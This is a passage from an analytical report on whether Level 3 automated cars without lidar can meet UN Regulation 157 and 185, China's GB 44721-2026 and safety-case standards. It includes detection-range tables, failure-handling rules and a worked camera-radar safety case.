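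The human driver further distorts the comparison. At Level 2, a crash happens only when the system makes a mistake and the driver fails to correct it. If drivers correct 99 of every 100 dangerous mistakes, a system with one crash per 100 million miles makes one dangerous mistake per million miles. The rate of dangerous mistakes matters for Level 3, but no crash database contains it. The bias can also run the other way, as in Philadelphia, where the NTSB concluded that the system had encouraged the driver to stop paying attention.

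Companies also report crashes differently. NHTSA requires operators of driverless cars to report more kinds of minor crash than makers of Level 2 cars must. Tesla can collect data remotely, which helps it learn of crashes that other makers may miss, yet NHTSA suspects it of under-reporting. KVIA notes that no federal rule requires Level 2 systems to record data during a crash, so it may be impossible to tell whether the system was on. A maker with few reported crashes may have a safe system, few users or poor records.

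Software is the hardest difference to control for, because each company writes its own and changes it every few months. The closest thing to a natural experiment came in 2021, when Tesla removed radar from the Model 3 and Model Y, so that otherwise similar cars left the factory with and without the sensor. But Tesla rewrote its software at the same time, and then ran the new software on many older cars without using their radars. The braking inquiry found some effects of the change in Tesla's data, but NHTSA published no crash rates for the two groups.

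Even without these differences, chance would make the effect of lidar hard to measure. If adding lidar prevented one death in five and two fleets were otherwise identical, each fleet would need to drive about 32 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with 95% confidence. Detecting the same reduction in injury crashes, at three per million miles, would take about 120 million miles per fleet. Waymo has driven more than twice that distance, but always with lidar. Tesla's customers drive that far in less than a day, by the company's figures, but mostly by hand and never with lidar.

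## What regulations and standards demand of a design without lidar

Crash records cannot show how much each sensor contributes, so a carmaker has to justify its design in other ways, preferably before the car goes on sale. The main rules for Level 3 come from the United Nations and China. Both specify how far away the system must detect other road users and how it must behave when something goes wrong, but neither requires lidar. A car without lidar can therefore be approved, though a few provisions make approval harder for some designs than for others.

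### Losing one sensor

Under paragraph 2.11 of United Nations Regulation No. 157, the loss of a single sensor is normally an ordinary failure, so the car has to keep driving for at least 10 seconds after the transition demand. Paragraph 5.4 lets it slow down in that time, but not stop unless the situation requires it. The system may start to stop immediately, and may no longer meet the other requirements, only after a severe failure.

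Paragraph 5.2.4 therefore still requires a car with cameras and radar to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle in its lane if it loses its cameras. The requirement applies up to the speed that the sensors and the weather currently allow, so the car can meet it by slowing down. If the radar alone can reliably recognise a stopped car only from 50 metres, the regulation's range table allows 70 km/h. Slowing from 120 to 70 km/h at 2 m/s² takes 7 seconds and 183 metres, during which the car is driving too fast for the radar's range. Braking at 4 m/s² only halves that time and distance. The car avoids this period entirely only if its radar can recognise stopped cars at full range without the cameras.

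Paragraph 5.5 is easier for this design to meet. If the lane markings are not visible during the minimum risk manoeuvre, the car may follow an appropriate path that takes account of the surrounding traffic and road infrastructure. Radar can provide much of that information.

The maker of a camera-only car would have trouble using the exception for severe failures. The maker declares which failures count as severe, and might want to include glare from a low sun that blinds every forward camera, because the car could then begin stopping at once. But the regulation reserves the category for failures with a very low probability, and a low sun is an everyday event. Glare fits better under one of the regulation's examples of an ordinary failure, the loss of data needed to calculate the car's path, even though nothing has broken. On that reading, a dazzled car has to keep driving for at least 10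 seconds, so the maker's realistic option is to have the car hand control to the driver before the glare begins.

### How far ahead the system must detect

Paragraph 7.1.1 sets a minimum forward detection range for each top speed, based on braking at 5 m/s². The last column of the table is the car's braking distance plus the distance it covers in half a second, or *v*²/(2 × 5) + 0.5*v*, with *v* in metres per second.

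| Top speed | Required range | Braking at 5 m/s² plus half a second |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 36 m |
| 70 km/h | 50 m | 48 m |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 60 m |
| 90 km/h | 75 m | 75 m |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 91 m |
| 110 km/h | 110 m | 109 m |
| 120 km/h | 130 m | 128 m |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 148 m |

At 80 km/h and above, the formula matches the required range to within about 2 metres. At 60 km/h the regulation requires 10 metres more than the formula gives, which leaves 1.1 seconds before the car has to brake.

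The sensors need a longer range than the table suggests, because paragraph 2.10 defines the detection range as the distance at which the system can reliably recognise a target and generate a control signal. If the software needs half a second of data to confirm an obstacle, the sensors have to pick it up 147 metres ahead at 120 km/h and 168 metres ahead at 130 km/h. A faint radar echo also doesn't count for approval until the software has decided how to respond to it.

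When a car cannot brake at 5 m/s², for example on a slippery road, the regulation requires the system to lower its top speed to suit. If a wet road allows only 3 m/s² and the range is 130 metres, the same formula gives a limit of 95 km/h instead of 120. Sensors with a longer range can offset some of this loss by raising the permitted speed.

Debris such as a tyre or a box matters greatly in the lidar debate, but the regulation covers it less thoroughly than road users. The approval test checks the range at which the system detects a road user, but not the range at which it detects debris. The duty to stop covers stationary vehicles, stationary road users and a "blocked lane of travel", and it is unclear whether a single tyre blocks a lane. The regulation does list a load falling from a lorry among the events that call for a transition demand, so a manufacturer cannot ignore debris altogether.

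The other hazard is a person walking across an unlit motorway, which gives supporters of lidar one of their best arguments. Paragraph 5.2.5.3 requires the system to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian crossing at up to 5 km/h, but only when the car is travelling at 60 km/h or less. At higher speeds the system only needs strategies that reduce the potential for a collision. A camera-radar car that often detected such a person too late could therefore satisfy this paragraph at 120 km/h. However, the system must stop for stationary road users in its lane at every permitted speed.

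Systems that change lanes also need to detect vehicles behind the car, where a front lidar doesn't help. If the system detects nothing there, it must assume that a vehicle is approaching at the edge of its rearward range, at the lower of 160 km/h and 30 km/h above the speed limit. In a regular lane change, the car must not force that vehicle to brake harder than 3 m/s² or let the gap shrink below the distance the car covers in one second. For a car changing lanes at 100 km/h on a road with a 130 km/h limit, this requires about 81 metres of rearward range. Good corner radars should have that range, and they measure the approaching vehicle's speed directly.

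### Poor visibility, ageing and single mistakes

Paragraph 7.1.5 requires the system to detect and compensate for conditions that shorten its detection range. Its examples are refusing to switch on, handing over to the driver and slowing down when visibility is too low. A camera-only car can therefore comply in fog by keeping the system off, provided it detects the fog. A company seeking approval must first describe this function to the testing body. NHTSA suspects that the function is defective in Tesla's Level 2 cars.

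Under paragraph 7.1.6 the maker must provide evidence that wear and ageing do not push the sensors below the minimum ranges during the system's lifetime. If ageing and a scratched cover reduce a sensor's signal by 30%, a lidar's range on a large surface falls with the square root of the signal, from 230 to 192 metres, and a radar's falls with the fourth root, from 300 to 274 metres. Both still have ample range. A camera is most vulnerable at the windscreen, where years of small stone chips scatter more sunlight across the image. A maker that tests glare only behind new glass would overestimate how well the camera works in a five-year-old car, so a lidar-free design needs tests with worn windscreens.

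Paragraph 7.1.8 bears most directly on the sensor dispute: "A single perception malfunction without failure should not induce hazardous event." It covers cases in which no component has failed but the software still makes an error. On a narrow reading, a malfunction is a momentary lapse, such as failing to detect a lorry in one image. Any system that tracks objects over time can compensate for that, with or without a second type of sensor.

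On a broad reading, a malfunction includes a mistake that lasts for the whole approach, such as a camera network that keeps classifying the pale roof of an overturned trailer as open road. Tracking cannot correct that, so the car needs another way to detect the trailer, which radar would often provide. A camera-only design would need a second network that makes different mistakes on the same images, and the experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues suggest this is hard to achieve. For a box on the road, though, a camera-radar car may be no better off than a camera-only one.

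The broad reading fits the paragraph's purpose better, since a rule that covered only momentary lapses would add little. But the paragraph uses the weaker "should" where most of the regulation uses "shall", although the maker must still demonstrate that its strategies are safe.

Investigators may also be unable to find out after a crash which sensor failed, because the regulation does not require the car to store what the cameras or radar detected. Paragraph 8 requires it to record events such as transition demands, emergency manoeuvres and detected collisions, each with its reason and a time accurate to one second. This minimum record would show that the system braked but not which sensor first detected the obstacle.

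### The UN rules of June 2026

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for automated driving systems in general, not just lane keeping. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists the main requirements. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system, an organised way of finding and controlling risks throughout the product's life. They must demonstrate, mainly through a safety case, that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. They must also keep monitoring and reporting its performance on the road.

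The rules exist in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. Countries that apply Regulation No. 185 recognise each other's approvals under it, as with Regulation No. 157. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) is a common text for countries such as the United States, China and Canada to put into their own law. The United States can adopt it with changes or not adopt it at all.

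Regulation 185 is not yet in force, so no car can hold an approval under it. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after the vote.

Regulation 157 will remain available alongside the new regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes an amendment that a UN working group sent to the June vote. The amendment would exempt a lane-keeping system from Regulation 157 if the system already has approval under the new regulation. A maker could then choose between meeting Regulation 157's fixed distances and times and making a broader case of its own. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets separate EU rules for fully automated vehicles,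 so it does not offer a route for Level 3.

The new rules deal separately with normal driving, critical situations and failures. After a fault it cannot handle, the car must reach a "mitigated risk condition", broadly a safe stop. The rules for the handover before that stop are less settled than in Regulation 157. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council argued in autumn 2026 that the text does not clearly define when a handover started by the system begins. They want the system to stop the car if the driver is not ready when the available time runs out, and to skip the handover if there is too little time for it.

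The length of the handover matters for a car without lidar because it determines how long the remaining sensors have to guide the car. Regulation 157 sets a minimum of 10 seconds. Under the new rules the maker has to justify the period, so it might plan an earlier stop for a car with weak backup sensing. The assessor would then have to judge whether stopping on a motorway is less risky than continuing to drive on those sensors.

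The non-binding guidance that accompanies the rules may help such a design. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide that also follows the UN's work, reports that the November draft expressly allows a system to combine live sensor data with information such as maps. A car that has lost its cameras could therefore rely on its map as part of the driving task, as long as it knows its position.

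Other parts are still changing. The United Kingdom has pointed out requirements that have no matching assessment, and vice versa. Japan wants the UN to consider rules for end-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles everything from sensor data to driving decisions, because investigators may be unable to reconstruct why such a system made a mistake. Such rules would affect Tesla and XPeng more than makers whose systems have separate checks. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, a proposed plan includes at least two rounds of amendments, with the last drafts due by January 2029.

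Monitoring vehicles after sale could eventually provide better evidence than crash counts, because near misses are far more common than crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the European Commission presented a test of simple warning measures on American recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best measure reported, the distance to the vehicle ahead, would rate a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Normal driving is so much more common than crashes that such a measure still raises many false alarms, but a manufacturer could use it to choose which recordings to inspect.

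### China's standard and the rumour about it

China issued its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. New cars must comply from that date, and all Level 3 and Level 4 cars on sale must comply from August 2028, according to 凤凰网科技's *机构解读中国L3自动驾驶国家标准* (2026), which reports an analysis by the market research firm Counterpoint Research. Counterpoint expects private buyers to be able to use Level 3 widely only in another two or three years.

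China's safety standard for automated driving systems replaces a voluntary one from 2024. IGARR's *China* (2026), an overview from a Brussels institute that follows vehicle rules, lists sections on driving, interaction with the driver, the maker's safety processes and the safety file, plus an appendix of extra requirements for Level 3 on expressways. The benchmark for the system is a qualified, attentive driver. Inspectors review the maker's safety file and then confirm its claims with tests. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that makers also have to test in simulation, on closed sites and on roads. China's industry ministry says the standard covers the core technical requirements of GTR 26, so a maker that prepares a thorough safety case for one should be able to reuse much of it for the other.

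On 19 June, while the standard was still a draft, a video creator claimed that it set a "hardware red line" under which Level 3 cars would need both cameras and radar, ruling out camera-only cars, and Level 4 cars would also need lidar. The claim spread quickly, partly because the creator gave the right date, 1 July 2027. XPeng vice president Yu Tao called it fake news the same evening.

Gasgoo checked the draft and found no clause that required radar, lidar or two types of sensor. The draft required redundancy in steering, braking, power and control, so that a single failure would not prevent the car from reaching a safe state. The rumour misrepresented this as a list of required sensors. The draft's requirements for sensing were based on performance. The system had to cover 9 metres to each side, detect further ahead as speed rises, and compensate for conditions that impair its sensors.

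Commentators still disagree about what those rules mean for camera-only cars. The car blogger 图说汽车 (2026), in *L3L4自动驾驶新国标，可能不是你想的那样，三句话给你讲明白*, argues that the draft does not require redundant sensing, only a sensible strategy for when sensors degrade, such as slowing down or switching the system off. On his reading, even a single camera would be acceptable if the maker could prove that it performs well enough throughout the car's life. He thinks the argument over sensors is misplaced because the draft also requires a Level 3 car to obey a police officer's hand signals or start a fallback response, which he believes no car on sale could do reliably, even with six lidars.

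Counterpoint, writing after the final version appeared, reaches almost the opposite conclusion. It says the standard sets clear requirements for redundant sensing, which cars with cameras, radar and lidar will find easier to meet. It expects camera-only cars to struggle to stay safe after losing a sensor, and to detect objects 130 metres ahead at 120 km/h in extreme weather. That distance is the same as in the UN table.

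The blogger is right that the draft did not prescribe sensors, but his argument for a single camera goes too far. If a car's only forward camera fails, the car has nothing to guide it through a handover, however well the camera has aged. He also uses "redundancy" to mean only identical spares, which leaves out the diverse redundancy that protects a car against glare.

Counterpoint's argument about a lost sensor is weaker than it looks, because a camera-only car with several overlapping forward cameras can keep working after losing any one of them. Its weather argument is also too strong if the final text, like the draft, lets the system slow down or switch off. A camera-only car would then have to detect reliably when fog cuts its range below 130 metres, but would not have to maintain that range. The standard would limit when such a car may drive itself, which would hurt its sales more than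 its chances of approval.

Under the first draft of a planned revision of China's traffic law, makers would have to ensure that drivers cannot activate the system outside its design conditions, and they would be responsible for traffic violations committed while it was driving. A system that must stay off in glare and fog would therefore need to recognise both reliably.

### Standards for the safety case

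Regulations give little guidance on how to find performance limitations, so engineers use ISO 21448 (2022), the standard on the "safety of the intended functionality". They first list the design's weaknesses, such as a camera's poor contrast at night, and the triggering conditions that turn a weakness into a danger, such as a dark tyre on dark asphalt. They can then improve the sensors or the software, narrow the operational design domain or make the system hand over control earlier. ISO 21448 requires no particular sensor, but a maker that leaves out lidar has to show that it dealt with each triggering condition in some other way.

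The process also has to deal with dangers nobody has thought of. If a design has 100 undiscovered weaknesses, and a car meets each of them once in a million hours, together they cause trouble once in 10,000 hours. A test programme of 10,000 hours would on average reveal one of them, and fixing it would remove 1% of the risk. This is a strong argument for a second type of sensor, which can protect the car from undiscovered weaknesses, provided the two types rarely fail together.

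UL 4600, a standard from the American safety organisation UL, covers the safety case, which consists of claims, evidence for each claim, and an argument for why the evidence is enough. It lists many topics that the safety case has to address and requires an independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark for crashes or detection. It mainly covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, so the safety case for a Level 3 system also has to cover the handover to a driver.

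ISO/TS 5083 (2025) applies more directly to Level 3. It gives guidance on designing, testing and monitoring automated driving systems at Levels 3 and 4, and on using the results to argue that the systems are safe. It is a technical specification, which has less standing than a full ISO standard. Companies use all three documents voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them.

Software updates complicate any safety case. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an AI management system that would build on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and govern how companies train and change their models, without requiring a new approval for each update. This would help carmakers that retrain their networks every few weeks. But retraining can change which objects the camera and radar networks both miss, so even with a sound process, carmakers would still need to measure joint misses again.

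### Self-certification in the United States

A carmaker in the United States certifies its own cars and needs no federal approval before it sells them. Federal safety standards cover equipment such as brakes and lamps, but none sets a detection range or a failure response for automated driving. If NHTSA suspects a defect, it can investigate and seek a recall. NHTSA therefore had to ask Tesla for detection distances in fog and glare after crashes, whereas Regulation 157 requires a maker to declare the system's detection range and describe how the system responds to poor visibility before approval.

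US states decide whether an automated car may drive on their roads, so DRIVE PILOT worked only in California and Nevada. On 31 July 2026 NHTSA began collecting comments for an update of its voluntary guidance on automated driving. The update may include chapters on safety cases and safety management, and comments are open until July 2027. A maker can therefore sell a car without lidar more easily in the United States than in Europe, but has less assurance that the regulator will accept the design later.

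### A safety case for cameras and radar at 120 km/h

Suppose a carmaker wants to offer Level 3 with cameras and imaging radar on motorways with a central barrier, by day and night, at up to 120 km/h, but not in fog, in snow or when driving towards a low sun. If the driver does not respond after a fault, the car has to travel 472 metres before it stops, by the same calculation that gave 524 metres at 130 km/h.

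The overall claim is that the system is acceptably safe within these limits. The table breaks it down.

| Claim | Evidence | Strength without lidar |
|---|---|---|
| The system recognises when conditions leave its limits | recordings of fog, spray and glare, checked against a separate reference sensor | fairly good, since radar can reveal vehicles that the cameras miss |
| It recognises vehicles and people 130 m ahead | track tests by day and night, with aged sensors and each sensor type on its own | good for vehicles, weaker for people at night |
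| It recognises small objects in time | thousands of varied encounters with tyres, boxes and other debris | weak, because it depends mostly on the cameras |
| Cameras and radar rarely miss the same vehicle | joint misses, counted separately for each condition | good if the radar handles stationary vehicles well |
| The car can drive 472 m after any single fault | tests with the cameras, the radar, one computer or one power circuit switched off | hardest on bends without cameras |
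| The driver takes over, or the car stops safely | trials with drivers who are reading or watching films | the same as with lidar |
| The system stays safe after sale | monitoring of near misses, and new tests after updates | the same as with lidar |

Some of this evidence supports more than one claim. For example, driving with the cameras switched off tests both the response to a fault and how well the radar detects stopped cars on its own. Regulation 157 also requires the system to treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, have confirmed in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available.

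The claim about small objects is the hardest to support. At 120 km/h, Valeo's target and the invented rate of one obstacle per 100,000 km allow about one miss in 7,000 encounters. Demonstrating this takes about 21,000 encounters without a miss. With two independent paths, each could miss one in 84, so about 250 encounters per path without a miss would be enough, along with evidence that the paths are independent.

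A test team that staged an encounter every five minutes would need 1,750 hours for 21,000 of them, which is feasible for a large carmaker. The team would have to vary the objects, road surfaces, light and rain, because driving past the same box on the same asphalt 21,000 times proves very little. If the system misses a single obstacle, the requirement rises to about 33,000 encounters. The required number also depends on how often debris lies in the lane. If the true rate is one obstacle per million kilometres, 2,100 encounters are enough, so measuring that rate on real motorways could save the carmaker more work than any improvement to the sensors.

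The maker can also make the claim easier to support by limiting the car to 80 km/h in the dark, which reduces the required range to 60 metres, about as far as dipped headlights reach. Headlights that keep the main beam on and mask out other vehicles would allow a higher speed, though not in dense traffic, where they have to mask much of the road. The maker could also argue that hitting a small box usually does less harm than hitting a stopped car, which would justify a looser target if crash data supported it.

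A lidar would add a second path, but not necessarily one that detects objects reliably enough. At the resolution assumed earlier, a tyre lying flat 130 metres ahead returns only about three points per scan, and the maker would still have to show that the lidar path misses no more than one object in 84.
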